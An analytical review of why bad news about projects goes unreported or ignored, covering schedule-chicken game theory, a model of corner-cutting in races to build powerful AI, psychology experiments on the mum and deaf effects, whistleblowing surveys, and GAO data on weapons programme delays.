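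Concealment is harmful in the simulation because the model assumes that a hidden fault passes to the next team as sound work and that late tests usually uncover it. Both assumptions are reasonable for a computer chip. The amount of concealment is an input, so the simulation does not show that schedule pressure causes it. Ford and Sterman base that claim on their fieldwork. They think concealment leads to more concealment, because delays strain the organisation's finances, which leads to tighter schedules and more hiding. The managers who hide problems best also win promotion.

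The model has passed one test by reproducing Python's progress curve fairly closely. The direction of the effect it predicts for concealment is more believable than the size. The researchers estimated that staff had concealed half of the faults they knew about, but nobody measured this, and there was no similar project with honest teams for comparison. The 1999 version of *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* also puts the effect of full concealment at 11 weeks instead of 15.

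### Schedule chicken

In schedule chicken, each team hides its own delay, hoping that another team will have to admit one first. Neckowicz (2011), in *Winning the game of schedule chicken*, recalls a software project that seemed to be on time for months, until the project manager announced a delay of several months while the boss was away on business. The boss had calmed down by the time he returned. This happened about four times, and the project finished about two years late. Each delay gave every team more time, but only one team was blamed for it.

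We can model this as a game between two late teams, A and B. At a progress meeting, each can admit its delay or stay silent. If either admits it, the date moves for both. If only one team admits its delay, that team takes 4 units of blame, and if both do, each takes 2. If neither does, the delay comes out when the parts have to work together, and each team loses 5. The numbers are invented. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

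| | B admits | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A admits** | −2, −2 | −4, 0 |
| **A stays silent** | 0, −4 | −5, −5 |

A game is in equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. This game has two such outcomes, one where A admits and B stays silent, and one where B admits and A stays silent. Each team prefers the equilibrium in which the other speaks, so a reputation for never admitting anything is valuable. Neckowicz calls a person with that reputation a "hawk".

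In a third equilibrium, each team chooses at random between admitting the delay and staying silent. Let *q* be the chance that the other team stays silent. Admitting is worth −4*q* − 2(1 − *q*) and silence is worth −5*q*, so the two are equal when *q* = 2/3. Both teams then stay silent about 44% of the time, and the delay is discovered late. If the boss halves the blame, *q* falls to 1/4 and the chance that both stay silent falls to about 6%.

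If the first team to admit a delay takes no blame, it loses nothing by admitting it, while a team that stays silent risks losing 5. At least one team then admits the delay in every equilibrium. Adding a small reward would make admitting the delay each team's best choice, whatever the other team does. Neckowicz recommends amnesty for people who disclose problems, and bonuses for finishing the whole project rather than one team's part. Such a bonus has a similar effect to amnesty because both teams lose it when the date moves, so neither gains by waiting for the other to admit the delay first.

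If the blame for being alone in admitting a delay is 6 instead of 4, and 3 each when both teams admit one, silence becomes the better choice whatever the other team does. Both teams therefore stay silent and lose 5 each, although they would have lost only 3 each if both had spoken. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Ford and Sterman describe the liars' club. In their version a team can also expose another team's problems, and the other team can retaliate, so people who expect to work together for years have good reason to keep one another's secrets. Most research on this dilemma aims to get the players to cooperate, but here management wants the teams to stop cooperating with one another.

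In a game of chicken, each reduction in blame makes mutual silence less likely, but in the prisoner's dilemma, reducing the blame from 8 to 6 achieves nothing, because speaking first is still worse than being found out with everyone else. Removing all blame would also protect teams that slacked, because the boss cannot easily tell them from teams that met an unforeseeable problem, as in Levitt and Snyder's model. The payoff table leaves out this drawback.

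Teams in this game can gain by staying silent because the date moves for everyone as soon as one team asks for more time. If the boss gave extra time only to the team that asked, a silent team would gain nothing by waiting. Neckowicz's evidence is her own experience and a colleague's, which shows that people recognise the pattern but does not show how common it is. Laboratory experiments have tested parts of the reasoning, such as whether people report bad news less often when they expect blame.

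### Races between rivals

Schedule pressure can also come from a competitor who may release first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. When *e* equals 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

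In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. In the cases where it would have won anyway, it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster, which costs *ε*/*n* on average. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

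*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

When every team knows every capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows, namely the lead divided by *e*. There is also an intermediate case in which each team knows only its own capability. For *μ* = 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

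| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% | 30% |

In this model, information about capabilities raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak has a stronger reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity between teams is low, though, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own.

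No one in this model hides anything, and every team knows exactly how unsafe its own system is, so a readiness warning would change nothing. Fewer teams or less enmity between them would help. For example, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts the model to firms that agree in advance to share extremely large profits, which makes losing less bad for them.

The result depends on the assumption that a team gets ahead by giving up safety. A reader in a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, objected that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. Where that is true, a team that skimps on those kinds of safety falls behind. This is a good objection for faults that customers notice at once, but a weaker one for rare or delayed harms.

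The teams also choose only once, so none can slow down in return for a rival's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. When the firms are level and not too far ahead of what is safe, both may pause. For some levels of danger, pausing together and racing together are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. The finding about information may also reverse once firms can respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. This is plausible, since a firm cannot easily reward restraint it cannot see.

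Modellers disagree about whether a greater danger deters racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that a greater danger favours pausing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it does not deter racing, because each player suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so its size cancels out of the decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium. Much seems to depend on whether a player's restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. If a rival will race regardless, a player who holds back gives up the prize and may avoid little of the danger.

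Nobody can directly test the race to build the first powerful AI, but researchers have tested a related game on volunteers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people ran rival companies for about ten rounds and chose safe or unsafe development in each. As the title reports, players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. This agrees with the race model, in which a team that knows it is weak takes more risk. However, the penalty for unsafe development may differ. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster harms the losers too. In a similar game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares people with language models, an unsafe step moves a company forward 1.5 units instead of 1, and only the winner risks a setback from its unsafe steps. A player who chooses unsafe development in the experiment is therefore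 not necessarily willing to endanger everyone else.

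## Experiments and surveys on sending and receiving bad news

In the models of concealed faults and schedule chicken, people keep quiet because they would suffer for speaking up. Psychologists have found that people also hold back bad news from strangers when the news is not their own fault. Other researchers have since studied software projects, where people can lose their jobs for speaking up, and managers who carry on after hearing a warning.

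### Keeping mum

The American psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser reported the mum effect in 1970. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the experiment. While each of 36 participants was busy with a dummy task, an experimenter came in looking for someone else, who had to call home for good news in one version and bad news in the other. The missing person, who was secretly working with the experimenters, arrived a little later. All but one of the participants told him that he had a message. When the news was good, 82% also told him it was good. When it was bad, only 26% told him it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

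Those percentages correspond to 14 of 17 people with good news and 5 of 19 with bad news. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that wide, but with so few people the true difference could be from about 30 to 80 percentage points. Participants in both versions said they felt equally responsible for passing on the message, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, a consultancy's summary of the research.

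In 1972 Tesser, Rosen and Conlee found that whether people pass on bad news depends on who is listening. When the person waiting for the call came back into the room, every participant with good news passed it on, but only half of those with bad news did. When an uninvolved third person came back instead, 85% of participants told them about the call and whether the news was good or bad. If the same happens at work, most engineers on a project may know about a fault while the manager it would embarrass does not.

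The effect also appears outside the laboratory. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if someone had lost them. When the message was important, finders returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, except in Madrid. Fear of blame can hardly explain this, because finders were unlikely ever to meet the recipient. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, cites a study of an agency for disabled people whose staff took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about an award.

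Psychologists disagree about why people hesitate to give bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked people to give test results to the person who had taken the test. Those who thought the test-taker could see them through a two-way mirror were much slower to give bad results than good ones, while those who thought they were out of sight were equally quick with both. Bond and Anderson concluded that people hesitate to look considerate. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found more evidence of real concern for the recipient. He asked students to imagine glimpsing a close friend's exam mark and then being asked about it by the friend. In the 309 responses he analysed, reluctance to share the mark averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted this reluctance much better than fear of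 blame did.

Fear of blame is probably stronger at work. Dibble's imaginary friend was solely responsible for the mark, whereas an engineer who reports a fault is often talking about their own work, which is why the agent in Levitt and Snyder's model wants payment for a warning. Reluctance is also a poor guide to what people will do. In Dibble's data, whether the news was good or bad accounted for 53% of the variation in reluctance but only 11% in how likely students thought they were to tell the friend. Some evidently expected to tell the friend despite their reluctance.

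Most of these experiments compare bad news with good news, which exaggerates how reluctant an engineer would be to send a readiness warning, because the usual alternative is a routine report rather than good news. In an earlier experiment, Dibble had 114 people give a stranger a high, middling or low test score. Their delay grew steadily as the score fell, so part of the usual gap between good and bad news comes from people's eagerness to share good news.

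Head and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which students played middle managers and had to tell junior managers whether the company had approved their budget requests. The students chose to deliver bad news face to face more often than by telephone or memo. The instructions required them to pass on every decision, so they could not stay silent. An explicit duty to report may overcome much of the reluctance to give bad news, but in this experiment the news went down the hierarchy, whereas a readiness warning usually goes up, to someone who can punish the sender.

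### Telling the boss

Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, tested people's reluctance to report a failing software project. They varied how much damage the failure would do if nobody reported it and how much misconduct the participant had seen, and asked separately about reporting inside and outside the organisation. The central claim of their model, which drew partly on research into whistle-blowing, is that people who think the news ought to come out feel personally responsible for reporting it, which makes them less reluctant to do so. The results accounted for a significant part of the variation in reluctance, and suggested that people treat internal and external reporting somewhat differently.

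*The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016), a near-exact replication, confirmed only some of this. People who thought the news should be reported did feel more responsible for reporting it, though only to someone inside the organisation. But those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, the reverse of the original result. Seeing a project as riskier did not reliably make participants think its status ought to be reported, and seeing wrongdoing had no significant effect on how responsible they felt.

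Petter and colleagues suggest that corporate scandals and the laws that followed may have made people more wary. If so, telling staff that everyone is responsible for safety could make them less willing to go to their own manager. But there is one experiment on each side, and a company would be unwise to base a policy on either. The failure to find an effect of risk is more troubling, since a reporting system depends on people speaking up more readily as the danger grows.

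Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani (1986) asked more than 300 employees of a large public utility, from eight levels of the hierarchy, how they handled information for their bosses. The Decision Lab reports that employees who trusted their supervisor and found them supportive were less likely to distort information, and especially less likely to withhold some of it. Employees who were unsure what their job required of them distorted more. Unlike the experiments, the survey covered people with real bosses, but it cannot show whether trust and support reduced distortion, because a supervisor may well become less supportive after noticing that a subordinate hides things.

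### Turning a deaf ear

People seem to blame the messenger. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, participants imagined a hospital visit at which one nurse gave them a biopsy result and another was there to book the next appointment. They liked the first nurse less when the news was bad, but felt no differently about the second. The effect was stronger when the bad news was unexpected or made less sense. A readiness warning is likely to be unexpected and harder to make sense of when it concerns a project whose reports have shown steady progress.

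Mark Keil, who studies failing software projects, used the term "deaf effect" in *Blowing the Whistle* (1998) for managers' failure to act on bad news they have received. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) describes one of the first experiments to test it. Participants played a decision-maker who receives a report of trouble. Those who thought the report relevant were willing to pull back from the project, and how relevant they thought it was depended on the credibility and gender of the person who made it.

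*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Michael Cuellar, 2007) describes an experiment about a release decision. In it, 105 undergraduates played a project leader who has just received a report of serious problems with a system. Management is pressing for the system to go into use, and the leader must either release it or hold it for further testing. Cuellar varied how credible the reporter was and whether reporting problems was part of that person's job. Both factors, along with the participants' own sense of the risk, influenced how relevant they thought the report was. Participants with more appetite for risk were less willing to change course.

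*An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) combines three laboratory experiments with a case study. Decision-makers tended to dismiss a report as irrelevant when they doubted the reporter and thought the project was unlikely to fail. They were also more likely to overrule it when they overestimated their control over the project or saw the organisation as highly political.

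It is often reasonable to give less weight to a less credible messenger. In the earlier example, a warning meant a 23% chance of a fault. If the testers had warned about twice as many of the fault-free systems, a warning would have meant only a 13% chance, and a manager would have been right to discount it. The effect of gender is harder to defend, unless the manager has evidence that men and women differ in how often they are right.

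Nuijten (2012), in *Deaf Effect for Risk Warnings*, examined why managers ignore even a credible messenger, such as an internal auditor. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, later reported two experiments on the relationship between auditor and manager. Participants who saw the auditor as a partner rather than an opponent thought the warning was more relevant and the risk higher, and were less willing to continue the project. The relationship mattered more to participants who felt in control of the project, and less when the scenario described the possible outcomes as losses instead of gains.

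This finding looks less impressive in light of the wording used in a later experiment that adapted the same scenario. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* reproduces that wording. One group read that the auditor, Mr Johnson, had a history of embarrassing project owners and was, in capital letters, an opponent "who is not to be trusted". The other group read that he was a trusted partner who helped projects to succeed. The descriptions differ in both how friendly he is and how much people trust him, so participants who ignored the untrusted auditor may only have been believing what they were told about him. A better test would describe two auditors with the same record of accurate warnings, one of them disagreeable.

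The later experiment mainly tested whether people are more likely to listen to an auditor who has the backing of senior management. Overall, the backing made no significant difference. It helped when participants saw the auditor as an opponent, but may have done harm when they saw him as a partner, perhaps because his advice then seemed like an order from management. The evidence is weak because only 78 of the 93 students gave usable answers, and these were split across four groups.

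*Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect* tested the effect of including in a warning what other managers would do in the same position. Participants who read this information were less likely to ignore the warning, particularly when it came from a partner.

These results pose a problem for organisations that want independent testers, because independence can make a tester look like an opponent. But they do not show that testers should work more closely with project teams. An auditor who spends years as a trusted partner may start to write milder warnings, and experimenters who write the warning themselves cannot detect this. The relationship can also change after a warning. Nuijten, Keil and colleagues (2019), in *Partners or opponents*, studied what auditors did after managers ignored them, and found that the auditors' response influenced whether the two sides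 ended up working together.

### Four errors of judgement

A manager who respects the person giving a warning may still misjudge the project, and that person may misjudge it too. Psychologists have documented several errors of judgment that affect release decisions.

Escalation of commitment occurs when people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Barry Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a company executive with research money to distribute. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive the first $10 million, while the rest read that someone else had chosen. Each student then learned that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million, while the other groups gave the previously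 chosen division about $9 million.

The task had no right answer, because a struggling division might have needed more research. But the students who inherited the failing division saw the same figures as those who had chosen it, so the difference of about $4 million came from having made the choice. An executive who approved a programme is therefore likely to be a poor judge of a warning about it. This gives an organisation a reason to bring in someone new for the release decision, even if it fully trusts the executive to be honest.

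People also tend to treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked participants to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. The spacecraft worked in one version, survived a fault because of where the sun happened to be in another, and did not survive in the third. The manager's decisions were the same each time, yet participants rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure. In a second task, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who had read that earlier rovers came through storms unharmed were more willing to drive, although everyone was given the same chance of damage.

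The engineers who accepted O-ring erosion on the space shuttle reasoned in much this way. Surviving a hazard is some evidence of how dangerous it is, but participants in the rover task already knew the probability of damage, so a few lucky escapes gave them no reason to feel safer.

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take even when they know that similar work has overrun. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55.5, and only about 30% finished by the date they had given. Even when they were asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, they predicted only 49 days.

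Nobody in that study had a boss to please or a budget to defend. As in Ford and Sterman's simulation, work can run late without anyone concealing anything. The staff may have believed in the date all along, and if so, rewarding honesty would not have helped. Buehler and colleagues found that students made more realistic predictions when the researchers got them to apply their past experience to the task. They also found that outsiders were less optimistic than the people doing the work, so a warning from outside the team that the date cannot be met deserves some extra weight.

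Hindsight bias affects the people who judge a warning afterwards. Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, compared with 57% among students who had read that the British won. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still affected their answers.

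An investigator who knows that a system failed is in the same position as the second group of students. A memo that raised the estimated chance of a fault from 10% to 23% will seem to have made the failure obvious, and the manager who overruled it will look reckless. If the system succeeds, the same bias favours the manager, because the memo then looks like another false alarm.

### What students in a role-play cannot show

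Most of the people in these experiments were students imagining a situation. The participants in the Belgian study of management support were 23 years old on average, with about three months' work experience, and took part in the last 20 minutes of a class. The researchers defend using students by arguing that students and managers process information in similar ways, and that Nuijten and colleagues got consistent results from students and practitioners. This reasonably addresses concerns about age, but the artificial setting is a bigger problem.

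Role-play may underestimate how often managers override a warning, because a student who delays a fictional release feels almost no schedule pressure. It could also overestimate this, because a manager who released a faulty system would be answerable for real damage and might take more care. The student also has no history with the project beyond reading a paragraph about it. And because the complete warning goes directly to the person with the power to act, Vaughan's structural secrecy cannot arise.

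The hardest limitation to overcome is that the scenarios usually describe a project in real trouble. A participant who continues the project is wrong by design, and the researchers count the decision as an instance of the deaf effect. Because the experiments contain no false alarms, they cannot show that people pay too little attention to warnings in general, although they can show that people pay more attention to a trusted partner than to an opponent. To test the general claim, researchers would have to give each participant a series of sound and faulty systems, state the losses from both kinds of error, and compare the decisions with the threshold *B*/(*B* + *H*).

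### Silence and retaliation at work

Interviews and surveys cover people who could lose their jobs for reporting bad news. Keil interviewed 42 information systems auditors, who check an organisation's computer systems and the projects that build them. He chose them from 75 who had volunteered after an earlier survey, and discussed whistle-blowing with about 30 of them. In the earlier survey, auditors had mostly agreed that detecting and reporting runaway projects was part of their job, with an average score of 4.1 out of 5. In the interviews, many were unwilling to do it. One said it would be "career suicide" for a junior auditor to tell an executive vice-president to scrap a favourite project. Another had lost a job after blowing the whistle and now had a house and a family to think of.

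Auditors who did speak up often had no effect. One wrote repeated reports until the company took them to lunch, thanked them and dismissed them. Another thought that senior managers had not believed the warning because the project manager, the head of information systems and an operations manager all contradicted it. The senior managers may have been unwilling to listen, or they may have been weighing one outsider's opinion against those of three people who knew the project well. Small audit departments had the most trouble. One interviewee said that auditors in banks have large staffs and that management listens carefully to them.

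One auditor in the group helped to stop a project that could have crashed the company's core business processes. The auditor thought that acting as a member of the team had helped, and described telling a project manager with an impossible deadline that the auditors would be "the ugly people here". Such an offer to take the blame removes the manager's reason for staying silent in schedule chicken.

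Keil kept interviewing until he heard nothing new, as is usual in exploratory research, so his interviews cannot show how common silence is. They also give only the auditors' side. Because he designed the study to learn how organisations rescue or abandon troubled projects, it provides little evidence, like an official inquiry, about auditors who raised the alarm over a sound project.

Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed 56 software project managers for *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007). They estimated that managers biased their status reports 60% of the time, about twice as often towards optimism as towards pessimism. The sample is small, and the managers were describing their own behaviour. A manager who reports too pessimistically may be exaggerating a problem to get more time or money, and executives who suspect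 this have some reason to discount a warning.

The highest figure for retaliation comes from a commercial survey of software engineers by Engprax, a software auditing firm. More than half of the engineers had suspected wrongdoing at work, and three-quarters of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation, according to ITPro's *Workplace retaliation is stopping software engineers from speaking out over malpractice*. As reasons for staying silent, 59% cited fear of retaliation from management and 44% cited worries about colleagues. ITPro doesn't give the sample size or explain how Engprax found its respondents. Engineers who had suffered for speaking up may have been keener to answer, and Engprax benefits if potential audit customers think that problems stay hidden. The survey also asked about wrongdoing, which is a more serious accusation than saying a system needs another month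 of testing. The three-quarters figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people face retaliation for readiness warnings.

Hunt's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Whistleblowing in Software Engineering*, describes cases from the health, transport and nuclear industries, drawn from interviews with software professionals, but doesn't give rates. Managers suppressed or covered up problems in breach of regulatory standards, and people altered software and documents to remove evidence of a fault, disguise it, or in some cases leave a trace for others to find. Some experienced engineers took their concerns to a regulator or professional body. Some less experienced staff kept quiet or confided only in colleagues, while others went along with the wrongdoing because managers threatened them.

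## What weapons procurement data show about unrealistic dates

A weapons programme has to state when it expects to deliver, and auditors can later compare that date with what happened. Procurement records don't depend on who chooses to reply, as surveys of engineers and auditors do. They also include programmes that went well, which inquiries into disasters leave out.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. Of these, 75 follow the conventional route, 23 follow a faster one, and six have not formally started. The Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on them.

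### Final dates that stay put

GAO measures the time from a programme's start to its "initial operational capability", when some units have the system in a minimal usable form and can operate and maintain it. Of the 75 conventional programmes, 43 have reached this point, taking 11 years on average. Another 17 have not, and by their own estimates they will take just over 12 years, counting planned time as well as any delay.

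Changes to a planned date are better evidence that it was wrong than a long wait is, because a submarine that takes 12 years as planned is on time. In 2025 GAO reported that six programmes had put back their first capability by more than a year. In 2026 only two had officially done so by a similar amount, but eight more had delayed the steps that lead up to a first capability, such as operational testing or the decision on full-rate production. Another six had no date while they worked out a new one. GAO left those six out of the average, which it expects to rise.

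The Navy's Columbia-class submarine programme estimates that its first boat will be delivered at least 18 months later than contracted, yet the date for a first capability has moved by only six months. In an upgrade to the F-22 fighter's sensors, a component failure delayed the first flight test from March to May 2026. The programme still planned to finish that stage in September and made up the time by shortening the flight tests, which created a risk of undiscovered defects.

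Keeping the final date is sometimes reasonable, because a good plan includes slack for small delays. GAO doubts that these plans have much slack left, since many of the same programmes have moved their final dates before. Its next few assessments will show whether it is right about the eight programmes.

Auditors can use records like these to work out how often dates are wrong and by how much, but not whether anyone had warned about them. GAO collects costs, schedules and questionnaire answers, mostly from the programme offices, and the managers of a programme that slips by two years may have ignored ten warnings or received none. The averages also leave out some of the worst cases. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled a new ground control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion. The system never delivered a capability, so it is not included in the 11-year average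 for programmes that did.

### Starting before the technology works

GAO attributes many of the delays to starting programmes with unproven technology. It judges how proven a technology is by its technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Level | What the developers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The basic principles hold, and there is an idea for using them |
| 3 | Laboratory studies of separate elements support the idea |
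| 4 | Basic components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | The components work with realistic supporting parts in a simulated environment |
| 6 | A representative prototype works in a realistic simulation |
| 7 | A prototype close to the planned system works in real conditions, for example in an aircraft |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests |
| 9 | The system works on real missions |

GAO recommends reaching level 7 before product development begins, or level 6 for satellites, which are hard to test in space. Below that level, a delivery date is partly a guess about how long it will take to solve problems that nobody has encountered yet. The date becomes less reliable as a system includes more new technologies, because the system usually needs all of them. If each has an 80% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, a system that needs four has only a 41% chance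 of meeting its date (0.8⁴). A late change to one technology can also force engineers to redo the parts around it, as in Ford and Sterman's simulation.

The Pentagon's faster route, called the middle tier of acquisition, is meant to produce a prototype or a usable system within five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had technologies at readiness level 6 or below, and some were at level 3 or 4. Eight of the 18 are still on the route, and seven of those still have immature technologies. Two hypersonic missile programmes have put off leaving it by at least a year. A programme to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber has already moved to the conventional route, and now expects its first capability 14 years after it began. Shelby Oakley, who directs this work at GAO, told Defense News, in remarks carried by Army Times, that programmes were using the fast route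 to develop technology: "This is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster."

As a contrast, GAO cites the F-15EX fighter, which started with technologies at level 7 or above and reached full-rate production within five years. The comparison is weak, though, because the F-15EX is an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s. A hypersonic missile would probably have taken longer whatever level its technologies started at. GAO does not compare the average delays of programmes that started above and below level 7, so the levels may partly reflect how ambitious each programme was.

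Mature technology does not guarantee a realistic date either. The Air Force is fitting the B-52 with a radar that already flies on some fighters, but production will start nearly 31 months late. Officials blame long waits for radars and late laboratory equipment, and say they underestimated how complex the installation would be. A high readiness level is therefore weak evidence that a date is realistic, even though a low one is a good reason to doubt it.

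Readiness levels are useful for giving warnings because they are available before anyone has built anything. An engineer can point out that a technology has never worked outside a laboratory without proving that it will fail. Such a warning is possible only if the programme has identified the technologies it depends on. Eleven programmes joined the fast route without doing so. One of them, the Army's XM30 fighting vehicle, identified its critical technologies seven years later, and several turned out to be immature.

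### Building before the tests are finished

Some programmes also start production before anyone knows whether the design works. The main argument against this practice, called concurrency, is the cost of repairs. Defense One (2022) quotes GAO's warning that building more F-35 fighters before operational testing ends raises the risk of expensive retrofits. At the time, the Pentagon was buying up to 152 F-35s a year.

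If *p* is the chance that testing will reveal a fault, *n* the number of aircraft already built, and *r* the cost of fixing each one, the expected repair bill is

*p* × *n* × *r*.

Suppose repairing a fault costs $3 million per aircraft, an invented figure. If the factory builds 152 aircraft a year, each year that passes before testers find an existing fault adds $456 million to the repair bill. Delaying testing therefore makes a fault more expensive to fix unless production slows too.

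F-35 production began in 2006, but the original development programme did not end until March 2024. By September 2025 the factory had delivered more than 1,100 aircraft, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Reason, a magazine critical of government spending, quoted the auditors' warning that the Pentagon was on course to buy a third of its planned F-35s before testing was complete. Aviation Week's *GAO Estimates F-35 Retrofit Costs At $1.7B* reported an early estimate of nearly $1 billion for rework on the first batches alone.

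These sums explain little of the programme's cost growth. The estimated cost of developing and buying the fleet rose by $163 billion between 2001 and 2012, to nearly $396 billion, and the $1.7 billion retrofit estimate is about 1% of that increase. Yet GAO names concurrency, along with inadequate knowledge, as a major driver of the growth. If GAO is right, concurrency must have added costs that the retrofit estimate leaves out.

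Delays to a later F-35 upgrade illustrate one such problem. Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft for new hardware and software that were still being tested. In 2024, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that new F-35s were going straight into storage, and blamed concurrency. All 110 aircraft that the company delivered that year were late, by an average of 238 days.

Concurrency can still be a sensible risk if the need is urgent and a fault is unlikely or cheap to fix. Officials on the F-22 upgrade are buying hardware for 30 sets of sensors before flight tests are complete, and say they have to take this risk to meet an urgent need. *21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans*, by POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the practice, accepts that the Pentagon knowingly risked ending up with less capable aircraft.

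A less obvious drawback is that concurrency makes later warnings less persuasive. In the earlier example, a faulty release did nine times as much harm as a needless delay, so a 10% chance of a fault justified holding the system. Suppose the factory has been running for years, so that a hold would leave hundreds of aircraft idle and do three times as much harm as before. The threshold rises to 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. A tester's report of a 20% chance of a fault should therefore be enough to hold the system before production starts, but not afterwards.

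Managers can still refuse a system they have already paid to build. The Navy began producing a longer-range version of its anti-radar missile before showing that it worked, and a software fault caused a flight test to fail in February 2025. The programme withheld some payments and told the contractor it would accept no missiles until tests showed they were safe and effective. The first deliveries, planned for late 2023, slipped to mid-2026.

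### Spending as a measure of success

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), written for a congressional discussion of waste, argues that the way the Pentagon budgets encourages programmes to start too soon. The process works roughly like this:

1. The Pentagon has to secure funding years ahead, before anyone knows whether the technology, design, money and time available are enough for the job.
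2. Officials award large contracts and commit the money quickly, so that they do not lose it to another programme.
3. Their superiors often judge success by how much they have spent rather than by what they have delivered.
4. The programme passes its early reviews on optimistic assumptions and appears to be on track.
5. When the assumptions fail, managers buy fewer weapons, drop features, or accept faulty systems years late.

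Under these rules, a warning is least welcome when it would be most useful. Someone who says in the first year that the date is impossible puts the whole budget at risk. By the fifth year the money is committed, so the same warning is much less threatening but also much less useful. The Navy, for example, ordered six frigates for more than $3.4 billion before completing their basic and functional design. In November 2025 it stopped work on four of them.

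GAO contrasts the Pentagon with leading companies, which review the case for each product at least every six months and hold back most of the money until they have a validated design. Its account of the Pentagon's incentives is plausible, but it is an interpretation of earlier audits. GAO chose its examples because they were wasteful, and it does not compare military programmes under different budget rules.

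The Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, is the clearest of these examples. It was supposed to give soldiers a display in front of their eyes, fed by sensors and a computer worn on the body. The Army began the project in 2018, with Microsoft as the main contractor, and developed three versions at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion.

Soldiers criticised version 1.0 in operational testing, and the programme did no operational testing of version 1.1. It built almost 10,000 headsets of these two versions, although an Army evaluation reported that they were difficult to wear and no better than existing equipment. Version 1.2 was meant to fix these problems, but GAO found that it did not do enough about the weight on soldiers' helmets or the poor performance in low light. The programme also skipped a planned operational assessment of this version. The Army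 has since put the early headsets into storage, transferred the contract to another company, Anduril, and decided to use 400 of the version 1.2 units to help design a successor.

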